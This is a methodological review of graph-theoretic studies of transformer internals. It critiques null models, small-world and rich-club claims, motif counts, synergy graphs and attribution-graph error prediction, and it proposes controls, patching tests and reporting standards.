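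In large graphs, null sampling may be the smallest of the three sources of variation. In the table, clustering in the 512-head null graphs varies by about 0.1% of its mean. *Looking Inside LLMs* studied Llama-3.2-1B, which also has 512 heads, at the same density. Taken at face value, the paper's results for the easiest questions give a mean SWI of 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.49 across three seeds. The seeds can't represent separately trained models, because the model's weights are fixed.

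Variation between models limits what a study can claim beyond the model it measured. Suppose σ varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts and 0.1 between training runs of the same design. The standard error of the average σ for that design is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{M} + \frac{0.2^2}{MP}}$$

for $M$ models and $P$ prompts per model. With one model and 10,000 prompts, it is about 0.10, almost all of it from the choice of model. With five models and 100 prompts each, it is about 0.046, although the study has only a twentieth as many graphs. Treating the 10,000 graphs as independent would give 0.002, which describes only how well the study measured that one model.

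The same mistake can produce spurious differences between models. With 10,000 prompts for each of two models, a gap of 0.01 in σ would be highly significant, even though two training runs of the same design would typically differ by 0.1.

Checkpoints from one training run aren't independent models. *Looking Inside LLMs* finds that SWI rises and prediction error falls across seven checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. If the checkpoints were independent, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance once in 5,040 cases. But the rankings of any two quantities that steadily rise or fall during training will match perfectly. The paper also compares six finished models, for which the corresponding chance is one in 720. Three are Qwen models and three are Llama models, and models in a family share much of their design and training, so they provide less evidence than six unrelated models would.

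The simplest way to test whether a whole design exceeds its null is to compute one value per trained model and count how many are above the null. If each value were equally likely to fall above or below the null, all five values from five models would be above it 3% of the time, and all four from four models 6% of the time. The test therefore needs at least five separately trained models to reach the 5% level.

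### Varying the choices

*A Path Already Walked* describes the number of free choices as the main methodological risk. It recommends that researchers report how much their results depend on the threshold, distinguish signed from unsigned effects, control for density, and separate discovery from validation.

A modest sweep might cover four densities (5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of possible edges), two edge measures, three treatments of sign (absolute values, positive edges only and negative edges only), and both directed and undirected versions. That makes 48 analyses. At the 5% level, about 2.4 would be significant by chance, so the best result alone is very weak evidence.

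The researcher should therefore choose one analysis as the main test before seeing any results, then report all 48. Each analysis needs its own null graphs, built with the same settings. A useful summary shows how the ratio varies across settings. A ratio that falls gradually towards one as density rises is no cause for concern, but a ratio above one at only a single density is much less convincing.

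When a result appears in only some versions of the graph, the difference between versions can help identify its cause. An excess found only with total effects probably comes from indirect routes, and one found only with absolute values comes from triangles of mixed sign. High efficiency found only in undirected graphs depends on paths that run against the direction of influence.

Related statistics don't count as separate confirmations. σ and SWI both contain the clustering ratio, so they will often agree. Fodor and colleagues found two subgraphs whose counts correlated at −0.999 across random versions of the same network.

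If there is no good reason to prefer a particular density or cut-off, the researcher can choose one using one set of prompts, write down the choice, and run the test once on another set. For a claim about models in general, the test must also use different models from those used to make the choice. *A Path Already Walked* suggests starting with two or three model families, one kind of prompt and one kind of component, and measuring both an effective and a functional graph.

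### Controls

Before interpreting any result, it's worth testing the method on graphs where the answer is known.

As a positive control, the researcher plants a rich club in a null graph by swapping edges. Each swap starts with two unlinked hubs, a and b, with b in a later layer. The researcher finds an edge from a to another head x in b's layer, and an edge to b from a head y that isn't a hub, then replaces them with edges from a to b and from y to x. This links the two hubs while preserving every degree and layer-pair count. After enough of these swaps, the test should detect the club.

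Varying the number of planted edges shows how weak a rich club the test can detect. Twelve hubs in different layers make 66 pairs, so a null model that links 30% of them gives about 20 edges. By a rough calculation, the hubs need about 27 edges, or a normalised φ of about 1.36, to pass a test at the 5% level with a single cut-off. A study with twelve hubs that finds no rich club may therefore have missed one with a normalised φ below that value.

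The starting graph's degrees must also leave some links among the hubs free to vary. If the degrees force every link among the hubs, as in the eight-head graph and a similar example from Jiang and Zhou, no degree-preserving test can detect the club.

For a negative control, the researcher draws a graph from the null model and runs the full analysis on it as if it were real. At the 5% level, about one such graph in 20 will come out significant by chance, so it's best to test many. Out of 200, about ten should be significant, and anything from four to 16 is unremarkable. If 40 are significant, the method is faulty.

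Jiang and Zhou tested a network built by the Molloy–Reed method, which links nodes at random once their degrees are set, and found a significant rich club, which they called surprising. A difference between how they generated the network and how they generated its null graphs could explain the result, as could the number of cut-offs.

The last check is to examine the null graphs. None should contain a repeated edge, an edge from a head to itself or an edge that the architecture forbids. Even one forbidden edge means the code is wrong. The graphs' degrees should match those of the real graph exactly, as should their layer-pair counts if the null model fixes them.

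### Reading mixed results

A statistic will often exceed its value under some null models but not others. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern, assuming the controls worked.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Above the density-only null, but not the null with in-degrees, out-degrees and layer order | The heads' degrees and layers explain the excess |
| Above a degree-preserving null that ignores layers, but not one that keeps them | Layer order explains the excess |
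| Above the null with degrees and layer order, but not the one that also keeps layer-pair density | Some layers influence each other more than others do |
| Below a null that ignores layers, but above one that keeps them | Links that the architecture forbids made the first null value too high |
| Above all the edge-swap nulls, but not above untrained models | The design or the edge measure produces the pattern without training |
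| Above untrained models, but not the strictest edge-swap null | Training changed the degrees or the influence between layers, but there is no sign of a finer pattern |
| Small p, ratio close to one | The difference is real but probably too small to matter |
| Large ratio, p above 0.05 | There are too few hubs or null graphs to tell |
| Ratio of exactly one, with no spread among the null graphs | The constraints left nothing to test |

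If the statistic is above every null and its ratio to the null values is sizeable, that is evidence that the graph has structure its degrees and layers don't explain. Testing whether that structure affects the model's behaviour requires separate experiments.

### What to report

*Looking Inside LLMs* describes its prompts, similarity measure and density, and states that its null graphs preserve degree. It doesn't give the number of null graphs or their spread, so readers can't calculate a z-score or p-value for its SWI figures. A complete report would state:

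- the models, how many of them were trained separately, and any checkpoints from the same run;
- the components used as nodes, and how the study combined token positions;
- the number and source of the prompts, and which ones it used for discovery and validation;
- the edge measure, whether it captures direct or total effects, and the treatment of sign and direction;
- the density, which edges count as possible, and the rule for pairs with no route between them;
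- what each null model preserves, the number of null graphs, the number of attempted swaps, and the share of original edges replaced;
- the real value, null mean, null standard deviation, ratio and empirical p-value, with clustering and efficiency given separately;
- every cut-off tested, and the correction for testing several;
- the variation between null runs, between prompts and between models, as separate figures;
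- the main analysis chosen in advance, the result that would have counted as failure, and the results of the full sweep;
- the results of the positive and negative controls, and of the check for forbidden edges.

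## What transformer graph studies have found, and against which nulls

*Looking Inside LLMs* comes closest to the kind of test described so far, because it compares the small-world index (SWI) of transformer graphs with that of random graphs. Its main finding is that models with a higher SWI do better on reasoning puzzles. The other studies covered here measure different statistics, and most use no random graphs.

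### Small-world graphs and reasoning performance

*Looking Inside LLMs* uses functional graphs, in which an edge joins two attention heads whose query vectors vary together from one question to the next.

The researchers took 400 puzzles from DRE-Bench, a test in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule. Half the puzzles involve attributes (Level 1) and half involve spatial relations (Level 2). They measured performance as the average loss per token of the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. The first comparison follows Pythia-6.9B through its training:

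| Training step | Loss, Level 1 | SWI, Level 1 | Loss, Level 2 | SWI, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.509 | 0.68 | 0.826 | 0.46 |
| 11,000 | 0.468 | 0.80 | 0.702 | 0.56 |
| 30,000 | 0.434 | 0.80 | 0.701 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 | 0.225 | 0.81 | 0.641 | 0.81 |
| 71,000 | 0.172 | 0.83 | 0.403 | 0.85 |
| 113,000 | 0.162 | 0.98 | 0.377 | 1.00 |
| 143,000 | 0.137 | 1.01 | 0.375 | 1.19 |

The other comparison covers six finished models:

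| Model | Heads | Loss, Level 1 | SWI, Level 1 | Loss, Level 2 | SWI, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1,600 | 0.082 | 1.82 | 0.241 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 0.095 | 1.59 | 0.281 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 0.098 | 1.38 | 0.299 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 0.114 | 1.22 | 0.340 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 0.138 | 1.19 | 0.341 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.169 | 0.92 | 0.580 | 0.93 |

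In both comparisons and at both levels, lower loss always goes with higher SWI. The researchers report the same trend in graphs built from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### Weighing the small-world result

An SWI of one means a graph scores no higher than its random versions. Pythia is below one at six of its seven checkpoints on each level (the Level 2 figure at step 113,000 is 0.9996), and Llama-3.2-1B is below one on both. The larger finished models therefore look small-world by this measure, but Pythia doesn't for most of its training. The low values are odd, because correlation usually makes a graph more clustered than its random versions. The paper gives only the combined index, so readers can't tell whether clustering or efficiency is responsible for the low values.

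The standard deviations printed beside these averages are hard to interpret. At step 4,000 on Level 2, SWI averages 0.459 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.67. Because SWI can't be negative, one seed must be near 1.2 and the other two below 0.15, which is hard to believe for one model at a fixed density. The deviations may be in different units, such as hundredths, in which case the seeds agree closely and the trends are much more reliable than they look. If the deviations are correct as printed, they are larger than most of the differences between checkpoints.

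Although the rankings match perfectly, loss and SWI change at different times. Between steps 11,000 and 71,000, Pythia made about 80% of its total improvement on Level 1, but only 9% of the total rise in SWI occurred. On Level 2, more than half the improvement came between steps 65,000 and 71,000, along with 5% of the rise in SWI. If small-world organisation supported reasoning directly, we would expect loss and SWI to change more closely together.

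Among the finished models, SWI also rises with size. The number of heads can't fully explain this, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers of 32 heads and still differ clearly in SWI. But larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways, any of which could affect both SWI and loss. Loss per token is also not strictly comparable between Qwen and Llama models, because they split text into tokens differently.

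The results may also depend on the text each model writes, because queries were recorded while each model generated its own answer, so a weak model and a strong one processed different words. The researchers left out the two hardest levels of DRE-Bench because models often fail them, which makes the answers unreliable for this analysis. Pythia's early checkpoints probably fail many of the easier puzzles too. Running every checkpoint on the same fixed answers would remove the difference in text.

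Canonical correlation also needs many more observations than dimensions. Queries in most of these models have 128 dimensions, and the researchers kept enough directions to cover 99% of each head's variance. If that leaves 60 directions per head, then by a rough calculation the strongest canonical correlation between two unrelated heads would be about 0.9 on 200 questions and about 0.7 on 400. The number of directions kept may change with training or model size, and this would change which heads receive edges. Shuffling the questions separately for each head and recomputing the similarities would show how large the effect is.

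The null model keeps degrees but ignores layers, which is the biggest weakness of the comparison. Heads in nearby layers read similar versions of the residual stream, and this alone may make their queries similar. If depth alone determined the edges, so that the strongest quarter of similarities joined every pair of heads within about 13% of the model's depth, SWI would be roughly 2.4, higher than any value in the two tables. A weaker preference for nearby layers would give values between 1 and 2.4, a range that includes most of the finished models. Similarity within single layers matters less. If Llama-3.2-1B had an edge between every pair of heads in the same layer and its other edges were random, its SWI would be about 1.1.

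A null model that also kept the number of edges within each layer and between each pair of layers would test this explanation. For now, the study gives reasonable evidence that SWI increases as Pythia trains, and that neither the heads' degrees nor the model's design accounts for the increase. It doesn't show that the organisation goes beyond layers, and we can infer little from its edges about how information moves.

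### Core heads, bridge heads and pruning

To find out where the association comes from, *Looking Inside LLMs* divides the heads into communities, which are groups with unusually strong links among themselves. A head's core score is the share of its connection weight that stays inside its own community. Its bridge score measures how evenly the weight is spread across communities:

$$\text{Bridge}_i = 1 - \sum_k \left(\frac{s_{i,k}}{s_i}\right)^2$$

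Here $s_{i,k}$ is head $i$'s total connection weight to community $k$, and $s_i$ is its total weight. The paper adds a tiny constant to $s_i$ to avoid dividing by zero. A head with all its weight in one community has a bridge score of 0, and one with its weight split equally among four scores 0.75.

The researchers then estimated each head's importance from how much the loss changes when the head's output is scaled slightly. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89% of the most important quarter of heads had bridge scores at or below the median, compared with 37% of the rest. High core scores were also more common among the most important quarter (49%) than among the rest (24%).

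Part of this difference could come from heads with no edges. Under the paper's formulas, such a head gets a core score of zero and a bridge score of one, the highest possible. At a density of 25%, up to half the heads could have none. If unimportant heads tend to have no edges, the scores would separate them from important heads without measuring anything about communities.

A high core score means one above the median, so about half of all heads should have one, but the reported shares imply about 30%. That is possible only if at least a fifth of all heads have exactly the median score. The comparison also doesn't control for layer, so important heads may have distinctive scores because of their layer.

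The researchers tested their interpretation by pruning, which sets a share of a model's weights to zero. Their method, Small-World Allocation (SWA), determines how much to remove from each part of the model. It ranks heads by both scores and gives each a pruning priority of

$$p_i = \tilde B_i\,(1-\tilde C_i)$$

where $\tilde B_i$ and $\tilde C_i$ are the head's percentile ranks for bridge and core. A head at the 90th percentile for bridge and the 10th for core has a priority of 0.81, while one at the 20th and 80th has a priority of 0.04. The average priority in a layer determines how much to prune from that layer, including its MLP block. The individual priorities then divide the attention pruning among the layer's heads.

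An existing pruning method, SparseGPT or Wanda, chooses which individual weights to remove. The comparison includes uniform pruning and two other ways of dividing the pruning between layers: FARMS, which uses statistical properties of the weight matrices, and ATP, which prunes later layers more heavily than earlier ones. The main measure is perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

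SWA had the lowest perplexity for all six models. Its largest gain over the best competing method was about 20%, for Qwen3-8B pruned to 70% sparsity with SparseGPT. The table gives the results for that model at 70% sparsity. The figures for the partial versions of SWA are the full method's perplexity plus the increases reported in the paper's ablation.

| How the pruning was divided | Perplexity with SparseGPT | Perplexity with Wanda |
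|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 30.1 | 71.1 |
| FARMS | 25.1 | 65.5 |
| ATP | 28.9 | 57.3 |
| SWA, layer scores only | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| SWA, head scores only | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| SWA, both | 20.1 | 52.6 |

The version that uses only head scores most directly tests whether heads with high core and low bridge scores matter more, and it does worse than uniform pruning with both methods. Pruning heads unevenly may be harmful in itself, which could hide a benefit from choosing the right heads. Shuffling the same scores among the heads of each layer would be a fairer comparison, but the paper reports no such control.

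SWA also preserves SWI better than the other methods, as one would expect if small-world structure supports performance. But performance can improve without an increase in SWI. When SparseGPT removed half of Llama-3.2-3B's weights, FARMS lowered perplexity from 24.0 to 15.9 and left SWI at 0.84. Even with SWA, five of the six half-pruned models had an SWI below one.

Wikipedia text is also a poor test of reasoning. The researchers separately measured how often pruned versions of Qwen3-8B answered abstract puzzles with a grid of the wrong shape. On one task, this happened 34% of the time with plain SparseGPT and 29% with SWA, compared with 6% for the unpruned model. Graphs built from mathematics, science or general-knowledge questions gave broadly similar gains in perplexity. This makes the method more useful, but suggests that the scores reflect stable properties of the model rather than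 anything specific to reasoning.

### An ablation graph across training

Rocchetti's ablation study of Pythia-14M measures influence directly by removing components. Its edges represent total effects because later components respond to each removal. The study builds graphs at six thresholds for each of the 143 checkpoints, but it doesn't compare them with random graphs or compute the small-world coefficient σ or the rich-club coefficient φ.

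The number of edges grew rapidly over the first 20,000 training steps, while the model was learning to complete a repeated name in the test passage. It then fell, and declined further between about 60,000 and 80,000 steps. Density showed no clear trend. Rocchetti interprets the rise and fall in edges as exploration followed by consolidation. These phases may be specific to that one passage and to zero ablation.

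Two hubs, the embedding (which supplies the initial numbers for each token) and the first layer's MLP block, had high out-degree for almost all of training. Layer order makes high out-degree more likely for both because they come early. Removing the embedding also takes away the model's most direct information about which tokens it is reading, so large effects are unsurprising. In this model, the four heads in the first layer can influence exactly the same later components as the MLP block, but none was a hub as consistently. Layer order can't explain that difference, although the block's larger size might.

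Closeness measures how short the paths are between one node and the others, so in a layered graph it depends on the direction in which paths are followed. Rocchetti describes components with high closeness as efficient spreaders of information, and for part of training these included the MLP block and several heads in the last layer. But components in the last layer can't influence any other component. NetworkX, the software used in the study, measures closeness along incoming paths by default, so the reported values probably show which components are easiest to reach.

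Average closeness rose during training, which is consistent with routes becoming shorter. But the number of edges also changed, and defining edges by total effects shortens paths by itself. Comparing graphs of direct effects at fixed density would show whether the routes became shorter.

### Feed-forward loops in attribution graphs

Circuit-Motifs, a tool by Michael J. Kenney, counts patterns of edges among three nodes in an attribution graph and compares the counts with those in rewired graphs. It is listed as a community project on Neuronpedia, an online platform for studying learned features. In an informal analysis of 99 graphs with 24 to 433 nodes, the tool compared each graph with 1,000 rewired versions. Feed-forward loops were more common than in the rewired versions in all 99 graphs, with a mean z-score of 25.7.

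The results suggest that the null model did not keep layer order, although it is described as keeping in-degrees, out-degrees and layer order. Five patterns that contain a reciprocal pair of edges, in which two nodes influence each other, had mean z-scores between −15 and −17, which means they were more common in the rewired graphs. If the rewiring had kept layer order, there would be no reciprocal edges, so the count would be zero in every graph and the z-score would be undefined. Layer order also rules out three-node cycles, yet these appeared less often than expected in 98% of the graphs, which raises the same problem.

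The rewired graphs therefore almost certainly contained backward edges. This is an inference from the published scores, not from the tool's code, but it changes how to interpret the main result. One of the graphs, for a prompt that the model refused, has 69 nodes and 876 edges, and its feed-forward loops have a z-score of 19. If 876 edges ran forward between random pairs of nodes, the graph would still have, by a rough calculation, about 40% more feed-forward loops than rewired versions that keep in-degrees and out-degrees but ignore order. Some triangles in the rewired versions would be cycles and others would include reciprocal edges, so fewer would count as feed-forward loops. In a graph of this size, that excess is several standard deviations.

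A real excess may still exist, because attribution graphs often contain both a direct and an indirect route between two features. But pruning towards the output and near-duplicate features in successive layers can also favour such patterns. The z-scores are a poor measure of the strength of the effect, since they rose steeply with the number of edges (a rank correlation of 0.86).

The similarity between graphs is also less informative than it looks. After correction for size, the average profiles of different kinds of task had cosine similarities of at least 0.90, where 1 means that two profiles have the same shape. But attribution graphs have no reciprocal pairs or cycles, so they all lack the ten of the 16 possible three-node patterns that contain one. If the null model allows those ten patterns, any two profiles will look alike.

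The choice of features also affected the result. On 21 prompts, feed-forward loops were the most overrepresented pattern in every graph built with ordinary transcoders. With cross-layer transcoders, chains of two edges were the most overrepresented in 13 of the 21.

### Graphs of synergy and redundancy

Other researchers have asked whether the activity of two attention heads together carries information that neither carries alone. They call such information synergy, and information available from either head redundancy. Depth perception is an example of synergy because it depends on comparing the views from both eyes.

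In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) gave several models 60 short prompts and recorded the size of each head's output at every token of a 100-token answer. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information the pair's activity at one token gave about its activity at the next, and separated the synergistic part of that information from the redundant part. Synergy was relatively strong in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones.

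They also treated the two sets of values as undirected graphs. In every model, the synergy graph had higher global efficiency, and the redundancy graph had higher modularity, meaning it divided more cleanly into groups. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, used nearly the same method on mathematical problems and reached the same conclusion. Neither study compared its graphs with random ones, and both interpret the pattern as a resemblance to the human brain.

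The synergy graph may be more efficient than the redundancy graph simply because synergy values are larger. Zhang and colleagues define the length of an edge as one divided by its weight, so doubling every weight doubles the efficiency. Dividing each graph's efficiency by that of versions with shuffled weights would remove the difference in scale.

Modularity doesn't depend on scale, but it may reflect the layer structure. If early heads are highly redundant with each other, and late heads are too, the graph will have at least two groups separated by depth. Shuffling the weights only among edges that join the same two layers would show whether there are groups beyond those.

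Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues checked whether the layer pattern comes from the architecture. In Pythia-1B, the concentration of synergy in the middle layers was absent at the earliest training steps and formed gradually. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this absence in untrained networks as a sign that the concentration is not an architectural artefact, which is a fair reading of the layer pattern. The efficiency and modularity results need the same check, because the published comparison across training covers only how synergy varies with depth.

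Both studies also removed heads to test their importance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that removing the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than removing heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. They also trained only half the heads of a small mathematics model. Training the synergistic half improved accuracy most with reinforcement learning, but the choice of heads made no significant difference with supervised training.

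These experiments provide causal evidence that the selected heads matter, but not that they matter because they are synergistic. Most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, and Zhang and colleagues found that skipping a middle layer disturbed later computation more than skipping an early or late one. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

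Zhang and colleagues also compared easy and difficult science questions. When they plotted the heads, synergy-dominated and redundancy-dominated heads were mixed together for the easy questions and formed two clusters for the difficult ones. They call this a "physical phase transition". Their evidence is a visual contrast between two sets of questions, with no intermediate levels of difficulty to show whether the change is abrupt.

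### Graphs that answer other questions

In some transformer graphs, the nodes are tokens and the edges are attention between them. Rocchetti points out that most earlier network studies of transformers used such graphs. A small-world token graph would describe how the model relates the words of a particular text, but not how heads and MLP blocks influence one another. Its shape would also change with the length and content of the text.

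Other researchers choose the graph before training. Rocchetti describes a 2020 study by You and colleagues, who built neural networks with different wiring patterns and found that the best performers fell within a limited range of clustering and path length. This is evidence about which designs learn well, whereas the studies above start with a fixed design and examine the structure that appears in the trained model.

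None of the studies in the table computes σ or φ on effective connectivity against an architecture-preserving null.

| Study | Nodes | Edges | Main statistics | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Looking Inside LLMs* | Attention heads | Similarity of queries (functional) | SWI, core and bridge scores | Random graphs with the same degrees for SWI, ignoring layers |
| Rocchetti | Heads, MLP blocks and the embedding | Total effects of removing a component (effective) | Density, degree, betweenness, closeness | Other checkpoints, but no random graphs |
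| Circuit-Motifs | Learned features | Attribution on one prompt (effective) | Three-node patterns | Rewired graphs with the same in-degrees and out-degrees, apparently with backward edges |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Heads, or experts in one model | Synergy and redundancy (functional) | Efficiency, modularity | No random graphs; early checkpoints for the layer pattern only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attention heads | Synergy and redundancy (functional) | Efficiency, modularity | No random graphs |

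## From a structural result to a claim about function

A test against a null model uses only the graph. If a researcher replaced a model's final step so that the model always output "the", each head's influence on later heads would stay the same, and so would σ, φ and their p-values, but no head would affect the answer. A significant result therefore shows that the components are organised in a certain way, but not that the model uses that organisation.

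*A Path Already Walked* addresses this by tying its failure criteria to predictions about more than the graph. Four of its eight tests are relevant to the graphs discussed here.

| Structure | Prediction | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Small world | Summaries of the hubs improve prediction on held-out data where single-component methods start to miss things | σ is at its null level and the summaries add nothing to single-component baselines |
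| Rich club | Hubs overlap with the important components more than chance predicts | Normalised φ is one or less, or the overlap on held-out data is at chance level |
| Communities | Groups of components match independently labelled functions, such as copying or refusal | The match is at chance level |
| Motifs | Motif profiles group fine-tuned models by their behaviour | The profiles no longer do so under calibrated null models |

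As worded, the small-world criterion allows the claim to stand when σ is high, even if the hub summaries predict nothing. A claim about function needs the stricter criterion in the paper's protocol for attention heads, under which the claim fails if σ is at its null level or adds no prediction beyond component counts.

### Predicting the effect of patching

The protocol's target is patching recovery, the share of the original behaviour that returns when a researcher restores some of the original activations. Suppose a model scores "Paris" 4 points above "Rome" on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 2 points below it on the Colosseum prompt. If copying ten heads' activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run puts "Paris" 1 point ahead, the gap has moved 3 of the 6 points, so recovery is 50%.

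To run the test, a researcher could draw several hundred random groups of heads and measure each group's recovery. A baseline model would predict recovery from the number of heads in each layer and the sum of their individual recoveries. A second model would add hub summaries. The paper doesn't define these, but they could include the number of hubs in the group or the average degree of its heads. The researcher would then compare the two models on new groups and new prompts. If the baseline explains 60% of the variation in recovery and the hub summaries raise this to 61%, the graph adds very little to the prediction.

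Even a large improvement might have nothing to do with small-world structure. A degree-preserving null keeps the number of hubs in a group and their average degree the same in every graph. If these summaries predict recovery, degree is informative, but the arrangement of the edges may not be. A better test uses summaries that change when the edges are shuffled, such as the number of edges within the group or the clustering around its heads. The researcher can compute these summaries in the real graph and in 99 null graphs, and check whether those from the real graph predict recovery better than those from nearly all the null graphs.

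### Overlap between hubs and important heads

The rich-club test compares the hubs with a set of important heads. It should measure their overlap against that of random sets with as many heads in each layer as the real ones. Suppose a model has 144 heads, the hubs are the 14 with the highest degree, and the important heads are the 14 whose ablation changes the answer most. Two sets of 14 drawn at random from the whole model share 1.4 heads on average and share four or more about 3% of the time, so an overlap of four looks significant. But if the hubs and the important heads all come from the same four layers, which contain 48 heads, chance alone gives an average overlap of 4.1.

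Importance also has to be measured on different prompts from those used to measure degree. Suppose all 144 heads are equally influential, and the measured differences between them arise only from the choice of prompts. If the same patching data determine both degree and importance, the two measures will have similar errors. If those errors have a correlation of 0.8, about eight of the 14 hubs would also rank among the 14 most important heads, by a rough calculation. With independent prompts, the expected overlap is 1.4. The second set of prompts should use different templates, not just different names.

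Some circularity can remain even with new prompts. If an edge's strength is its effect on the answer, a head with many strong edges affects the answer almost by definition. Pruning an attribution graph towards the output creates a similar problem. It is safer to define edges by the change in the receiving head and importance by the change in the answer.

The protocol in *A Path Already Walked* uses held-out patching effects as edges and held-out patching recovery as the target, so the two must come from different held-out prompts. If the researcher also uses prompts to choose the density or the degree cut-off, those prompts must form a third set.

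### Removing the club, then only its links

Hubs can be important individually even if the links between them don't matter. A lesion test removes the whole club and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of other heads. The comparison heads should match the club in layer, degree and individual effect, because removing a group of influential heads will do more damage than removing a group of weak ones, whether or not the influential heads are linked.

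No control group can match the club on degree if the club consists of the 14 heads with the highest degree. One solution is to draw many groups of 14 from the 40 highest-degree heads. The groups should have the same number of heads in each layer and similar total degrees and individual effects, but different numbers of edges among their members. If removing groups with more internal edges does more damage, this is evidence that the edges matter.

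The size of the joint effect also helps show how the heads work together. If they can replace one another, removing any one does little, and removing all of them does more damage than the sum of the individual effects. If they work in sequence and each is essential, removing one already breaks the sequence, so removing the rest adds little.

Ablating a hub also removes its effect on heads outside the club and on the output. To test only the links within the club, the researcher keeps every hub active but changes its input. The residual stream is a sum, so at each hub's input the researcher can subtract what the earlier hubs wrote and add what they wrote on a replacement prompt. All other components still read the hubs' current outputs. This is path patching applied to every edge between hubs at once, and it takes one more run per pair of prompts once the activations are stored.

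As a comparison, the researcher cuts the same number of edges from hubs to other heads, matched for strength and for the layers they join. Suppose ablating the club lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%, but cutting either the edges within the club or the comparison edges lowers it only to 88%. The hubs are then important, but there is no evidence that their direct links to one another matter more than their links to other heads. This result wouldn't show that the hubs work independently, because information could still pass between them through an MLP block or another head.

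Researchers can use the same method to test whether a model uses the short routes in a small-world graph. They cut the long-range edges that shorten the most paths and measure the damage. They then compare it with the damage from instead cutting edges that are equally strong and span as many layers but shorten few paths.

### Self-repair

Ablation can underestimate a head's importance because later components may compensate for its loss. *A Path Already Walked* calls this the Hydra effect and cites McGrath and colleagues (2023). *Interpretability in the Wild* had earlier described backup heads in GPT-2 small that mostly take over copying the right name when the usual heads are disabled.

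Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the answer's score, and later heads restore 0.7 of that when a researcher ablates it. The measured loss is 0.3, so the head may not appear in the importance set. If the researcher repeats the ablation with all later components held at their original values, the loss is the full 1.0, and the difference of 0.7 measures the repair. Reporting both losses is better than choosing one, because the 0.3 describes the model's resilience and the 1.0 describes the head's usual contribution.

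Self-repair also complicates the lesion test. Two heads that back each other up may each have a small individual effect, so matching on that effect would pair them with heads that actually contribute little. The researcher should therefore also match on the effect measured with later components held fixed.

To test whether a rich club explains the recovery, the researcher needs a list of the heads that change their contribution after each ablation. Only components computed after the ablated head can compensate, so hubs in later layers must be compared with other heads in the same layers that have similar individual effects. If the hubs compensate no more often than those heads, the rich club doesn't explain the recovery.

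The edge measure can also make this test circular. A backup head responds when the head it replaces is ablated, so if the graph defines edges by ablation, that response creates an edge between them. A group of mutual backups could then look like a rich club even if its members exchange little information in normal use. Measuring edges by patching between similar prompts, and using ablation only to study repair, reduces this problem.

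### Predicting errors from attribution graphs

Two studies have tested whether the shape of an attribution graph can reveal a model's mistakes. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning steps that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote for problems in Boolean logic, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They built a graph for each step, pruned it, and trained a classifier to predict from the graph's features whether the step was correct. In *CodeCircuit*, He and colleagues applied the approach to individual lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B. Zheng Zhao was a lead contributor to both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

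Both report AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random wrong step a higher error score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the best result from a classifier trained on only one of the same study's other tasks or languages.

| Task | Steps or lines that are wrong | AUROC, graph features | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
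| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 61.6% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 69.6% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 57.0% |
| Python | 18.4% | 79.9% | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| Java | 38.3% | 68.1% | 57.5% | 62.2% |
| C++ | 33.2% | 72.2% | 59.1% | 59.3% |

The graph features beat every baseline when the training and test tasks match. Most of the baselines are fixed formulas based on the model's confidence or its hidden states, whereas the graph method learns from labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the hidden states, but these classifiers scored only 53% to 56%. The paper by He and colleagues includes no such comparison.

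Even with an AUROC of 92.5%, the classifier is far from reliable at detecting errors when they are this rare. About 12 of every 1,000 arithmetic steps are wrong. To catch 95% of those errors, the classifier also has to flag 37% of the correct steps, so only about 11 of the roughly 377 steps it flags would be errors.

The studies provide only limited evidence that topology matters. Zhao and colleagues removed each group of features in turn for the arithmetic task. Removing the topological features lowered AUROC by 1.6 points, to 90.9%. AUROC fell further, to 89.6%, without the overall counts and measures of output confidence, and to 88.3% without the features' activation and influence. The 1.6-point drop may understate topology's value because the groups overlap, but the paper doesn't report how well topology alone predicts errors. He and colleagues report no comparable breakdown.

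Even those 1.6 points may not come from how the edges are arranged. The topological features include the number of edges, density and node degrees, all of which stay the same in a degree-preserving null. Only some of the others, such as path length and betweenness, depend on the arrangement. Neither study compares its graphs with random ones or uses σ or φ.

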